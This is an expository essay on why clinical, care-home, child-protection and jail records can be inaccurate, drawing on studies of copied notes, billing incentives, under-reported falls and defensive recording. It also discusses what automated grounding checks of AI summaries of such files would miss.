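Ten negative answers took a while to write in a paper record, but a template in an electronic record can insert the whole list, along with normal findings for every organ. The doctor then edits whatever was abnormal. If the doctor edits nothing, the note describes a complete examination with normal results.

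Michael Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used software that tracks the source of each character in a note. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, they analysed 23,630 hospital progress notes by 460 clinicians. In a typical note, the author had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%. Medical Xpress' *Inpatient progress note content often cut and pasted* (2017) gives typed shares of 11.8% for residents (doctors in specialist training), 14.1% for hospital physicians and 16.2% for medical students. All three figures are below 18%, so the two sources probably use different averages, but both put the typed share at less than a fifth.

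### Nine doctors under observation

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared doctors' notes with what happened in two American emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. The doctors were fully licensed residents still training in emergency medicine. The researchers told them that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, but not that it would check their notes. Twelve doctors took part, but three withdrew over privacy when they learned the real purpose, leaving nine doctors and 180 patients.

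Two audio recorders ran in the examination room while a trained observer, usually an undergraduate, ticked off each step of the examination on a form. One of two emergency physicians later listened to the recording and marked which body systems had come up. When a symptom could belong to several systems, the scoring favoured the doctor by raising the count for the conversation and lowering the count for the note. For examinations, Berdahl and colleagues counted only wording that implied a visible act. They counted "Lungs clear to auscultation", because auscultation means listening with a stethoscope, but not "Respirations unlabored", which a doctor can see from the foot of the bed.

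The notes documented symptoms in a median of 14 body systems, which is all of them, but the recordings covered a median of 5. The recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the shortfall came from the statement that all other systems were negative, which doctors used in 97 of 177 notes. Among the systems that doctors listed individually, the recordings confirmed 54.2%. For physical examinations, the observers confirmed 760 of 1,429 verifiable systems, or 53.2%. The median encounter lasted 6.6 minutes, a short time to ask about 14 systems and examine eight parts of the body.

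The gaps varied with what had brought the patient in. Berdahl and colleagues sorted some of the recorded examinations by that reason, and the table shows how many in each group the observers did not confirm.

| Reason for the visit | Ear, nose and throat examinations | Heart and lung examinations | Abdominal or genitourinary examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat complaint | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
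| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genitourinary complaint | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

The cells where the examination matched the complaint add up to 7 unconfirmed examinations out of 101, and the other cells to 75 out of 155, or nearly half. The notes were more accurate about examinations whose results the doctor needed. A doctor has to press on the stomach of a patient with stomach pain to decide whether the patient needs surgery, but seldom needs to look in that patient's throat. A throat examination still added to the count of organ systems on which the fee depended.

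The chest column fits less well, because observers confirmed 37 of 45 heart and lung examinations even in patients with abdominal complaints. Perhaps emergency doctors listen to nearly every chest, from habit or because a heart attack can feel like indigestion. "Need" therefore has to include what doctors routinely want to know about any patient, as well as what they need to know about the current complaint.

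An examination may have taken place even if the observer did not confirm it. A student observer can miss a quick look into the mouth, and the doctor may have gone back to the patient when no observer was there. A supervising physician also signed each note and could edit it, so some entries may describe that physician's examination. To account for the results in the table, these explanations would have to apply far more to throat examinations than to abdominal ones. Observers confirmed all eight throat examinations in patients who had come about their ears, nose or throat, so they could recognise one, though eight is a small number. Berdahl and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this way of sorting the examinations by relevance.

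The rate comes from nine trainees in one programme, so it can't be applied to doctors in general. Their accuracy was similar at both hospitals, although one used scribes (people who type the note for the doctor) in nearly every visit and the other used none. A confirmed entry shows only that the doctor examined that part of the body, and the recorded finding may still be wrong.

Two findings side by side in one note can deserve very different levels of trust. A grounding check splits "Abdomen soft, throat normal" into two atomic claims with the same source, author and verdict. To distinguish how far each can be trusted, the checker needs the reason for the patient's visit.

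### The effect on the bill

Berdahl's figures alone do not show that payment was the cause, because doctors who accept a template out of habit produce the same text as doctors who want a higher fee. Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How accurate is the medical record*, worked out how errors in the notes affected the bill. Actors posing as patients visited 36 physicians unannounced and secretly recorded the visits, and the researchers compared 105 notes with the recordings.

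The study found 636 errors, with at least one in 90% of the notes. In 181 of them, the physician recorded something that did not happen, and in the other 455, the physician left out something that did. The omissions were two and a half times as common and did not raise the physician's fee, so haste explains them better than billing does.

However, the errors that changed the billing level mostly raised it. The note justified a higher level than the recording in 21 cases and a lower one in 4. The notes justified level 4 for 40 visits, while the recordings justified it for 23. Careless errors alone would have raised and lowered the level about equally often. This pattern could arise without anyone intending to cheat, because a template designed around the billing rules pushes every note toward a higher level.

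Telling doctors about the problem helps a little. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sent actors posing as patients on 217 visits to primary-care practices in New Jersey. The clinicians had agreed to the visits but did not know when they would happen. After two visits each, they received a coaching call and a report on what they had done and what they had documented. The rate at which they documented tasks they had not performed then fell from 18% to 16%. The share of recommended steps they carried out rose more, from 46% to 56%.

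In a 2008 survey, more than half of the physicians said they had engaged in questionable documentation practices, such as recording information they had not obtained themselves or writing notes on patients they had not seen or examined. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, summarises the survey in *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011).

### After the rules changed

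All of these visits took place under the old rules or close to them. On 1 January 2021, CMS stopped counting the history and the examination towards the level of an office visit. Doctors now do as much of each as is medically appropriate and choose the level by the complexity of their decision making or the time spent. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* (Coleska, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change on 1 January 2023 for emergency departments, where levels are now based on decision making.

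With the reward gone, the long lists of negative answers should shrink. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary-care doctors in San Francisco. Of these, 84% reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems, and 41% reported spending less on the history of the illness and the examination. But in software logs for 64 of the doctors, writing time fell only from 31.55 to 30.39 minutes per visit, and the doctors who felt the most relief were not the ones whose time fell most. The small fall does not show that the unwanted text is still there, because templates may have supplied most of it, in which case removing it would save little time.

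Meanwhile, billing levels rose. In the five emergency departments that Coleska and colleagues studied, the share of visits at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points in early 2023 and the share at level 5 by about 1.5, while level 3 fell by about 8. The rules for critical-care visits had not changed, and their share stayed the same, so a sudden influx of sicker patients is an unlikely explanation. In *Outpatient Visit Current Procedural Terminology Code Level Selection Trends in Hand Surgery*, level 4 rose from 7.8% of visits in spring 2019 to 50.5% in spring 2021.

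The revisions sped up an existing trend. Schwartz, Claxton and colleagues (2023) found in *Outpatient Visits Are Growing More Complex* that billing levels rose from 2004 to 2021 among people with insurance from large employers, even for common problems such as headaches. Trilliant Health's *Changes in Coding Intensity Suggest How Upcoding Is Happening Across Outpatient Settings* (2025) reports that level 4 visits grew from 38.5% to 45.0% of primary-care office visits between 2018 and 2023. The research firm suspects that documentation templates and billing strategies contributed, but accepts that patients may also have become sicker.

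A higher billing level doesn't necessarily mean a less truthful note. *From Free-Form to Framework*, a 2026 study of a template for the decision-making part of emergency notes, cites research in which only 37.5% of residents' charts had the correct billing code. It adds that residents are especially likely to bill too little, so part of the increase may be a correction of earlier underbilling.

Software companies make the same argument about their AI tools. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association blames AI billing tools for about $942 million in extra spending over two years and found no matching increase in treatment, while vendors say the tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). AI scribes are part of the same dispute. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports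 $1,004 more revenue per provider each month at one health system.

Payment rules can also affect what goes into a care-home file. Medicare announced a new way of paying nursing facilities in 2018 and introduced it in October 2019. *Too Sick to be True*, a 2026 study, compares diagnoses on the facilities' claims with those on hospital claims over the same years. After the announcement, nursing facilities recorded 0.83 more diagnoses per claim than expected from the hospital trend, an increase of 7.1%. Leaving out the year between announcement and introduction raises the figure to 10.6%. The announcement is unlikely to have made residents that much sicker. The facilities may have started to list real conditions they had previously left out, or applied the criteria for some conditions too loosely, and claims data can't separate the two.

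None of this work on billing levels put an observer in the room, so it shows where the incentive moved but not how many entries are true. In an American note written before the change, the long list of normal findings is the least trustworthy part. In a newer note, the reasoning also deserves scrutiny. Coleska and colleagues explain that a doctor can now justify a higher level by writing why a scan was unnecessary, or why they considered a strong painkiller and decided against it. The five departments gave their staff ready-made phrases to help with the new rules. Even an observer in the room couldn't verify that a doctor had considered a scan, as they could an ear examination.

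### Copied text and busy days

Copying has causes besides payment. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all the notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020, more than 104 million in total. Their program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked it as duplicate if the same ten words had appeared earlier in that patient's notes.

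Duplicates made up 50.1% of all words, and their share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. A little under half of the duplicated text came from a different author. Nurses' care plans and doctors' progress notes, which staff have to update at least daily, consisted mostly of duplicates. Notes about a single event, such as a telephone call or an operation, contained less duplication. The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount is probably higher, though some matches between authors may come from shared templates.

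Steinkamp and colleagues call copying a rational response to software that requires a complete new document for every encounter. Much copied text is still true. A patient's allergy, for example, is still there the next day, and a doctor who leaves it out may hide it from the next reader. But a copied observation carries the new note's date. If a doctor listened to a patient's chest on Monday and copied the result into each daily note through Thursday, the file shows four examinations when only one took place.

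Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, examined how workload was related to the way notes were written in an intensive-care unit in Portland, Oregon. They had 60,127 notes from 2017 to 2022, with a log of where each character came from. In residents' notes, copied text grew from 42% to 56%, while text they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. On days when a resident had more notes than usual to write, the share of templated text rose (a correlation of 0.23), the share of typed text fell (−0.21), and the share of copied text hardly changed (0.07). The correlations are weak, but they are in the direction one would expect if busy doctors let software fill in more of their notes.

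One reviewer then checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against the rest of the file, including the medication chart, X-ray reports and signed orders. The reviewer found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. One note repeated "no new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had since had two X-rays. Another still described a heart drug as being stopped after doctors had restarted it. The reviewer looked only at copied text, so the count is not evidence that copied text is worse than typed text. Outdated statements, which made up 58 of the 521 errors, were the only type that became more common as the share of copied text rose.

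The reviewer found 450 errors in the assessment and plan, 71 in the review of imaging, and none in the physical examination. Yet 76% of the notes had copied text in the examination, and in 18 notes the whole examination came from another author. The reviewer probably found no errors there because the file contains nothing to check the examination against. An X-ray report can contradict "no new imaging", but no other document records whether a doctor listened to the patient's chest on a given day. A grounding check that searches the whole file would miss these errors for the same reason.

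### Charts of routine care

Care staff also often lack the time to chart as they work. Suppose two carers look after ten residents who need turning every two hours through a ten-hour night. If each of the 50 turns takes six minutes and needs both carers, turning alone takes five hours, half the shift. They also have to answer bells and change sheets, and walking to a screen after each turn would add more time. So carers often finish the rounds first and fill in all the charts later, which is called batch charting.

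A chart filled in this way can be entirely true. But at six in the morning, a carer remembers the usual routine better than what happened that night. She knows the staff did a round at about two, but she may not remember that they left a sleeping resident alone, and she may record the usual care in the empty two o'clock box. *Data Quality–Driven Improvement in Health Care*, a 2024 review, links entering data in batches long after the event to less complete and less accurate records.

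Turning charts can mislead researchers as well. Sharp, Schulz Moore and McLaws (2019), in *Two-Hourly Repositioning for Prevention of Pressure Ulcers in the Elderly*, surveyed the records of 80 residents of eight Australian care homes. According to the records, staff repositioned 73 residents at risk of pressure ulcers every two hours, day and night. Of these, 25 died with at least one ulcer. Sharp and colleagues use this result to question two-hourly turning, and their subtitle asks whether it is patient safety or elder abuse. They may be right that it does not work, but some of the turns may never have happened, and a survey of records can't show which explanation is correct.

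The night-time entries may be less reliable than the others. In Latimer, Chaboyer and Gillespie (2015), *The repositioning of hospitalized patients with reduced mobility*, observers checked patients every 30 minutes for 24 hours. Staff repositioned them frequently during the day and evening, and least often at night. These were hospital patients, and their care plans may have called for fewer turns at night. Still, a chart that shows the same interval between turns at night as during the day is worth checking.

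Researchers seem not to have directly compared charted turns with observed ones, so there is no figure for turning charts comparable to Berdahl's 53.2%. The nearest evidence is on the ulcers themselves. *Nursing documentation of pressure ulcers in nursing homes* compared the records with examinations of the residents and found inaccuracies. An examiner can check the record of an ulcer the next morning because the ulcer is still there, but can't check a charted turn that way.

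### Signs in the file

Copying, templates and batch charting each leave traces that a reader or a program can look for. Every trace also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have produced it | When it means little | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording in successive notes | Copied or templated text | The phrase is standard, or the condition is stable | The whole passage in earlier notes, and in other patients' notes |
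| A complete list of normal findings | A template built for a payment rule | The visit was a full assessment, for example on admission | The reason for the visit and its length |
| Evenly spaced times | Batch charting | The form offers only fixed times | The time at which staff saved each entry |

The reason for the visit is the most useful thing to know when judging whether "lungs clear" in the care-home doctor's note records a real examination. If the doctor came because the resident had a cough, the finding mattered to the decision and the doctor probably listened to her chest. If the doctor came about a rash on her leg, the words may have come from the template. Berdahl's percentages come from American trainees in emergency departments, so only the direction of the finding, not its size, applies to a care home, especially one in a country with different payment rules.

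The next thing to check is the wording. Steinkamp's ten-word window would not flag "lungs clear" alone because the phrase is too short, and thousands of doctors type it afresh every day. The surrounding paragraph is better evidence. If the entire examination matches last month's, including a misspelling or a catheter that a nurse has since removed, someone copied it. VeriFact loses this evidence when it removes exact duplicates.

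Other people's entries from the same day may help to check a finding. AHRQ PSNet's *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses copied examination findings that the doctors may never have observed. Someone investigating the quality of care could conclude from such a note that the team had ignored the nurses' notes or had not examined the patient. If a carer in the home charted wheezing that morning, a doctor's "lungs clear" needs an explanation. The finding is somewhat more credible if the doctor based a decision on it, as in "chest clear, so no antibiotic for now", although in American notes that kind of reasoning now also helps to set the fee.

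An entry such as "Repositioned every two hours" needs a different check. Many electronic charts record both the time of the care and the time someone saved the entry. If the chart lists turns at midnight, 2:00 and 4:00, but the carer saved all three entries between 5:52 and 5:55, she charted them in a batch. The turns may still have happened, but she reconstructed the times afterwards. Exported text often includes only the time of the care, so a developer has to ask for the save time.

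Other residents' charts can reveal more than her own. Two carers cannot turn ten people at exactly two o'clock, so if all ten charts show that time, it at best identifies the round. A grounding check that searches only one person's file cannot detect this. A conflict within her own file is stronger evidence. If the daily notes record that an ambulance took her to hospital at one, the initialled entry for two o'clock is false.

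Entries such as "asleep, left until 3" or "refused" make the chart more credible, because a carer filling boxes from memory has little reason to invent them. Measurements of movement would be better evidence. *Characteristics of Nursing Home Resident Movement Patterns* reports how often nursing-home residents changed position over 24 hours, whether on their own or with staff help. A night without any change of position would therefore disprove the chart, but five changes wouldn't show whether a carer had come into the room.

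## Finding entries and omissions produced by audit and legal risk

Inspectors of care homes and children's services usually arrive after the work is over, so they rely heavily on the file, and staff know this when they write. Payment rules mostly gave American doctors a reason to add text, but inspection and the fear of blame also give staff a reason to leave out or understate things they might be held responsible for. Researchers have found some of these omissions by comparing an institution's reports with records that someone else kept.

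### Work arranged for the auditor

In the 1990s the accounting scholar Michael Power used the term "audit society" for the spread of performance measurement and checking through public services in Britain and elsewhere. Garfinkel and Bittner had earlier described clinic staff who kept a folder ready in case of questions. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that auditing changes the work as well as the records. In his account, organisations change themselves so that outsiders can inspect them, by setting up control systems and reports. Over time, staff come to treat those reports as the facts of their performance, even when they know how much the reports leave out.

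Power's paper is theoretical and does not count false entries. Power also defends audit in one respect, arguing that an aim is easy to neglect when nobody records it and that an audit trail makes it visible. A care home that introduces a turning chart may turn its residents more often, but its staff may also fill in the night's charts all at once at six in the morning.

Eileen Munro, who reviewed English child protection for the government in 2011, saw a similar problem in inspections. She told the magazine of BASW, the British Association of Social Workers, that she had been alarmed to find Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, judging the quality of care from computer records alone. The inspectors "had no evidence on whether children were actually benefitting", she said. An inspector who works this way is doing a grounding check, comparing a council's claim to good practice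 with the council's own records. Good records may show only that staff have learned what inspectors look for.

### "Has the child been seen?"

Researchers have observed this in children's services in England and Wales. In 2000 the government made the "initial assessment" a separate stage in handling reports about a child. A public inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old whom several London agencies had failed to protect, added pressure in 2003. Social workers had one day to decide what to do about a report and seven days to finish an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. They followed the steps in a national computer system, the Integrated Children's System, which tracked the deadlines.

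*The Chiasmus of Design*, by Wastell, White and Broadhurst, describes what 15 assessment teams in five local authorities did under these rules. The researchers observed staff at work and in meetings, and read case files. By the end of the fieldwork in 2009, they had spent 280 days on this and held 12 focus groups and 60 interviews (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010, *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work*). A typical department received about 300 reports a month. One team leader described having 50 in the inbox to clear by the end of the day, and agreed that this made closing them more likely.

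Some teams logged an assessment as complete to meet the seven-day target but kept the case open while they gathered more information. Wastell and colleagues count this among the safer workarounds, since the child got more attention than the deadline allowed. But the workaround also put a false completion date in the file. A summary stating that staff finished the assessment within seven days would therefore pass a grounding check despite being false.

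Another workaround produced an entry that was literally true. A social worker told the researchers how a new manager had advised answering the question "has the child been seen?" The manager said the question did not specify who had to see the child, so the social worker could put "yes" and then make clear that a teacher had seen the child. The social worker objected that a teacher had probably seen Victoria Climbié too. Anyone who reads the whole form will learn that a teacher saw the child, but an export of the ticked boxes will contain only the "yes". A summariser working from that export might write "the child was seen on 4 March", and most readers would assume that a social worker had made the visit. To catch this, a check has to treat who saw the child as part of the claim.

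The assessment form was about ten pages long, with more than twenty free-text boxes on the child's development and surroundings. Social workers at all five sites had started filling in only the report at the front and the outcome at the back, a practice they called "front and back-ing". At one site, the researchers read 65 children's records and found it very hard to form a picture of the child or the family from them.

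Some of the text that workers did enter was unreliable for other reasons. The system required a separate record for each child in a family, so workers wrote one general account to fit all the siblings. One admitted to massaging the information on each child and writing about "the children" in the plural when the case was likely to end in no further action. Busy teams asked students to catch up on records for cases the students knew nothing about. The system locked entries after 24 hours, and correcting one later required special permission, so workers left poor wording in place. If "the children presented as happy" appears in three siblings' files, a grounding check will mark the statement as supported for each child, although the social worker may have talked to only one of them.

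A team may also leave part of a form blank because it thinks the questions are insulting. Broadhurst and colleagues interviewed a student social worker in a team for disabled children, where the standard form had a large section on "parenting capacity". Parents who had asked for help with a son or daughter could take offence at such questions, and the student increasingly moved away from the form. A reader who did not know the team might take a blank in that section to mean that nobody had considered how the parents were coping.

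Teams also sorted reports by who had made them. They often treated neighbours and relatives as suspect, and they routinely classed anonymous reports as malicious, even though a family friend who had twice reported concerns about Victoria Climbié had asked to remain anonymous. When a grandmother reported concerns about a baby, a team leader telephoned the health visitor, who had seen the baby recently and thought things were less bad than the grandmother had alleged. The team took no further action. The health visitor may well have been right, but the file then holds a relative's allegation and a professional's reassurance, so it would support a summary that called the grandmother's concern exaggerated.

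Wastell and colleagues call their tone "designedly polemical" and focus on teams under pressure. Teams with fewer reports and more staff relied less on risky shortcuts. The study gives no rate of false entries, and England has since replaced the separate initial assessment. In *Performing 'initial assessment'*, Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010) blame deadlines and audit demands more than individual workers, which suggests a new form with similar deadlines would produce similar shortcuts. Some of the gaps have certainly lasted. O'Keefe (2025), introducing a study of how practitioners record their work, notes that research and child abuse inquiries in several countries keep finding serious shortcomings in how records represent the child.

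### Writing with a complaint in mind

Targets apply to a whole team, but a complaint or lawsuit may name one person. Defensive recording means writing or omitting an entry with that possibility in mind. Iriss' *Thinking about social work writing*, which draws on research by Theresa Lillis and colleagues, lists defensive recording among social workers' main worries about paperwork. They fear that recording becomes part of an "auditable, monitoring, defensive system" and loses its original purpose.

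It is hard to tell which entries are defensive. Whittaker and Havard gave 90 social work students several scenarios, including one in which a social worker records a disagreement. According to The Social Care Elf, a site that summarises research, 33% of the students thought this was severely defensive, 20% mildly defensive, and 29% not defensive at all. They were all on one course in one part of England, so one might expect them to agree more than the profession as a whole.

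A defensive entry can also be true and useful. For example, a note that the writer disagreed with a decision protects the writer if the decision turns out badly. The next reader also learns from it that the decision was contested, which a tidier file would not show.

Fear of lawsuits can affect notes even where lawsuits are rare. Heimer (2006), in *Responsibility in Health Care*, lists anxiety about malpractice suits, clinical guidelines and the growth of research as three reasons why American medicine has become so full of rules. Heimer adds that people typically talk about suing more than they sue, because they use the threat to make and enforce rules. Many also believe that the state backs a rule when it does not. A carer whose manager warns that an empty box will end up in court may fill in every box, even if no court has ever examined the home's charts.

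### Falls that ended in hospital

American nursing homes report on themselves to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, through the Minimum Data Set. Staff fill in this form when a resident arrives, every 90 days after that, and when the resident leaves, including for a hospital stay. They have to record whether the resident fell and how serious any injury was. CMS uses the answers to calculate the share of residents who had a fall with major injury, and publishes each home's rate on a website for people choosing a home. The rate for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's star rating. Reporting a serious fall therefore makes a home's published figures worse.

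The hospital that treats the resident bills Medicare separately, using codes for the injury and its cause. The hospital has no stake in the home's rating, so its bill is independent evidence of the fall. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry matched such bills to the homes' forms for 2011 to 2015 in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) used a similar method for the year from July 2022 in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). The earlier figures in the table come from the trade news site McKnight's.

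| | Sanghavi and colleagues, 2011–2015 | HHS OIG, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Major-injury falls found in hospital bills | 150,828 | 42,236 |
| Share that homes reported | 57.5% | 57% |
| Share reported, long-stay residents | 62.9% | 73% |
| Share reported, short-stay residents | 47.2% | 46% |

The overall share hardly changed in a decade. The inspector general also included people in private Medicare plans, so the two columns cover slightly different populations, and the improvement for long-stay residents may be smaller than it looks.

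Homes with the lowest published fall rates, between 0 and 2%, had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital bills, compared with about a third for homes with published rates of 5% or more. This pattern is partly automatic, because CMS calculates the published rate from the homes' own reports, so omitting falls lowers a home's rate whatever its reasons. The comparison shows that a low published rate is weak evidence of few falls, but it does not prove that homes hide falls to look good. One large New York home had 13 falls in the hospital bills and reported 3. It had five stars and a published rate of 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

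Star ratings did not help identify the homes that reported well. Five-star homes left out 45% of the falls and one-star homes 43%. Location and ownership mattered more. Rural homes left out 31% and other homes 48%, while for-profit homes left out 45% and government-owned homes 33%. By state, the share left out ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. The differences are large enough that the national figure is a poor guide to any particular home.

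HHS OIG counted a fall as unreported if the form did not show at least one fall with major injury, even if staff had recorded the fall but thought the injury was minor. For example, a home may have sent a resident to hospital with a sore hip and learned of the fracture later, although CMS expects homes to correct the form when that happens. OIG did not determine why falls were missing. The homes' daily notes may well mention many of them, since somebody usually has to arrange the journey to hospital. A check that searches both the notes and the form could find the conflict, but a check that uses only the form would support the claim "no falls with major injury".

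*Accuracy of infection reporting in US nursing home ratings* notes that the form's answers were highly reliable during development and testing, including when research nurses and the homes' own nurses assessed the same things. In ordinary use, homes reported only 59.7% of the pressure ulcers for which residents went to hospital, close to the figure for falls. The published ratings may explain the difference, but staff may also take more care when they know a researcher will compare answers.

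Agencies that send nurses to patients' homes can more plausibly say they didn't know about a fall, because the nurse is absent most of the day. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found that these agencies did not report over half of the serious falls among their patients.

In response, CMS has begun to audit some of the nursing homes' forms against their medical records, which will catch a fall that is in the notes but missing from the form. Because that audit is another grounding check, it will pass a form if staff left the fall out of both. CMS also plans to add hospital bills to the calculation, so that the result no longer depends entirely on what the home wrote.

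Hospital bills record only the falls that put someone in hospital. If a resident slips from her chair and a carer helps her up, no outside body creates a record. These studies do not show what share of such falls homes write down. It could be higher than 57%, because a fall without major injury does not affect the published rate, or lower, because the incident form still takes time and nobody outside the home would notice if it were missing.

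### Rounds on paper and on camera

Records of routine checks have the opposite weakness, since staff can enter a check they never made. The US Justice Department's inspector general documented a case in a 2023 report on the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein in a New York federal jail in August 2019. Officers in his unit had to look in on prisoners about every 30 minutes, count them at fixed times, and sign for both. Investigators compared the signed paperwork with surviving security video and interviewed staff. They found that officers had made no count after 4 p.m. on 9 August and no round after about 10:40 p.m., although the paperwork showed that they had made them all. Officers found Epstein unresponsive at about 6:30 the next morning, and two of them later admitted to falsifying the records.

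One night in a jail can't show how often care home records are falsified, but the jail's sheets resemble a turning chart, with a row of times and a space for initials. Both officers were working overtime. The false paperwork was complete, regular and consistent with the rules, so anyone who compared it with the jail's policy would have concluded that staff had done everything required. A summary of it would have fully passed a grounding check.

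### Words that discredit a person

A note can also protect its writer by making someone else seem unreliable. If a resident's daughter complains about the home, earlier entries calling her "difficult" will help the home's defence, whether or not anyone wrote them for that purpose.

Goddu and colleagues tested the effect of such wording in a 2018 experiment with 413 medical students and trainee doctors. Each read one of two notes about an imaginary man with sickle cell disease who had come to hospital in severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used neutral language and the other cast doubt on him, for instance by presenting him as dependent on narcotics. Those who read the second note had a more negative attitude towards him and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain. A grounding check would pass an accurate summary of either note.

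Doctors use such wording in real notes, and more often about some patients than others. Beach and colleagues (2021) searched more than 9,000 notes from an American clinic for signs of disbelief, such as quotation marks around a patient's words and verbs like "claims" and "insists". The odds of a note containing a quotation were about 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of it containing a judgmental word were about 25% higher. Word counts cannot show what a particular doctor thought. Quotation marks may express doubt, but they may also preserve the patient's exact words, which a later reader needs.

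The person a file describes can sometimes correct it, though often years too late. Pierre (2022), in *An Open Letter to the Social Worker Who Wrote My Case Files*, describes the shock of requesting the files from her own time in care after she had become a social worker. This is one person's account, but unlike most readers of a file, she was present for the events.

Summaries can make the problem worse by changing a verb. If the file contains "daughter says she can't come on weekdays" and the summary changes "says" to "claims", a judge that looks only at facts will pass it, because the reported fact is the same. The change should fail, because the summarising model has added doubt that wasn't in the file. If the file already contained "claims", the check couldn't fail the summary on those grounds.

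### What courts ask of a business record

In US federal courts, the rule against hearsay generally excludes written statements offered as proof of their contents. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) makes an exception for the records of a business or other organisation. Someone with knowledge of the events must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time they happened. The organisation must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The reasoning is that an organisation relies on its own records, so its staff get into the habit of accuracy and someone is likely to notice mistakes.

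Even then, the other side can have the record excluded by showing that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of preparation, "indicate a lack of trustworthiness".

The best-known case on this point is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which is older than the rule. In 1940 a train hit a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, killing a woman and injuring her husband, who sued the railway. The train's engineer gave a statement to a railway manager and a state official two days after the accident. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record, but the Supreme Court refused to admit it. The railway might well have collected such statements after every accident, but the Court said that their "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading" and distinguished them from payrolls and bills of lading, which a railway needs in order to operate.

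This approach is useful for a grounding check because it judges a record by how it was produced, without needing to know whether it is true. In a care home, the question is whether staff used the entry to look after the resident. A dietitian who changes a resident's meals because of a recorded weight needs that weight to be right and may notice if it is wrong. Berdahl's emergency doctors were likewise more accurate about the examinations whose results they needed. If the only likely reader of an entry is an inspector, nobody in the home will find out that it is wrong.

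The requirement of knowledge also helps. In *Johnson v. Lutz*, a 1930 New York case, the court excluded a police report of a road accident because the officer had not seen the accident and had relied on bystanders, who had no duty to report accurately. Care files contain many second-hand statements of this kind. The carer who wrote "ate well at lunch" may have heard it from a colleague or the resident.

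A companion rule, 803(7), lets a party use the absence of a record to show that something did not happen, but only if the organisation regularly kept records of that kind of event and nothing suggests that the absence is untrustworthy. A check that accepts "no falls" because it finds no incident form tests neither condition.

The legal test works less well when a document has several uses. After a fall, night staff read the incident form and put a mat beside the bed, but the form also goes to the insurer. Identifying the form's primary use would not settle whether to believe it. Regular record-keeping can also mislead. The jail's officers filled in their round sheets regularly, and the sheets would have looked like ordinary business records to anyone who had not seen the video.

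Courts also depend on an opponent who has a reason to look for problems in a record and a lawyer to do it. Nobody does this when software checks a summary. A jury may still disbelieve a record that a judge has admitted, but the reader of an AI summary may see "supported" and not question the statement further.

Whether a record can be used as evidence also depends on who wants to use it. If the engineer had admitted that he was driving too fast, the injured husband could probably have used the statement against the railway under a separate rule on statements by an opposing party's employees, even though the document and its purpose would have been the same. By the same reasoning, a form that staff filled in for the insurer is good evidence for "found on floor, call bell out of reach", but not for "call bell within reach".

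### Two statements from the care-home file

"No falls in October" comes from a monthly review that a manager reads and an inspector may sample. No carer needs it to look after the resident, so a mistake in it wouldn't disrupt her care. The first check is whether the home regularly records falls at all, which requires looking beyond her file. About half of US nursing-home residents fall each year, according to a government estimate cited by HHS OIG. If a home with 40 residents has no incident forms for six months, its staff have probably stopped filling them in, and the lack of a form for her is very weak evidence that she didn't fall.

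The next step is to look for records written for another purpose. A hospital letter or ambulance record would be best, because staff at the home did not write it. Within the home, staff may have recorded a dressing on an elbow, a request for a physiotherapist, a change in how they help her to stand, or a call to her daughter after a fall. A carer who avoided the word "fall" may still have written "small skin tear, dressed" on 19 October. Such an entry doesn't prove a fall, since fragile skin can tear when someone helps a resident into a cardigan, but it gives the reader a date to ask about. If the slip caused no injury and nobody wrote anything about it, this search will find nothing, even though "no falls" is false.

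The entry "Daughter has disengaged from care planning" has a different weakness, because the staff member who wrote it may know that the daughter missed two meetings but can't know from her absence why. An inspector may ask why no relative took part in the care plan, and "disengaged" places the responsibility on the daughter, so the home has a reason to prefer that word. Missed appointments are also easy to document, and Wastell and colleagues saw social workers fall back on recording them when they had spent little time with a family.

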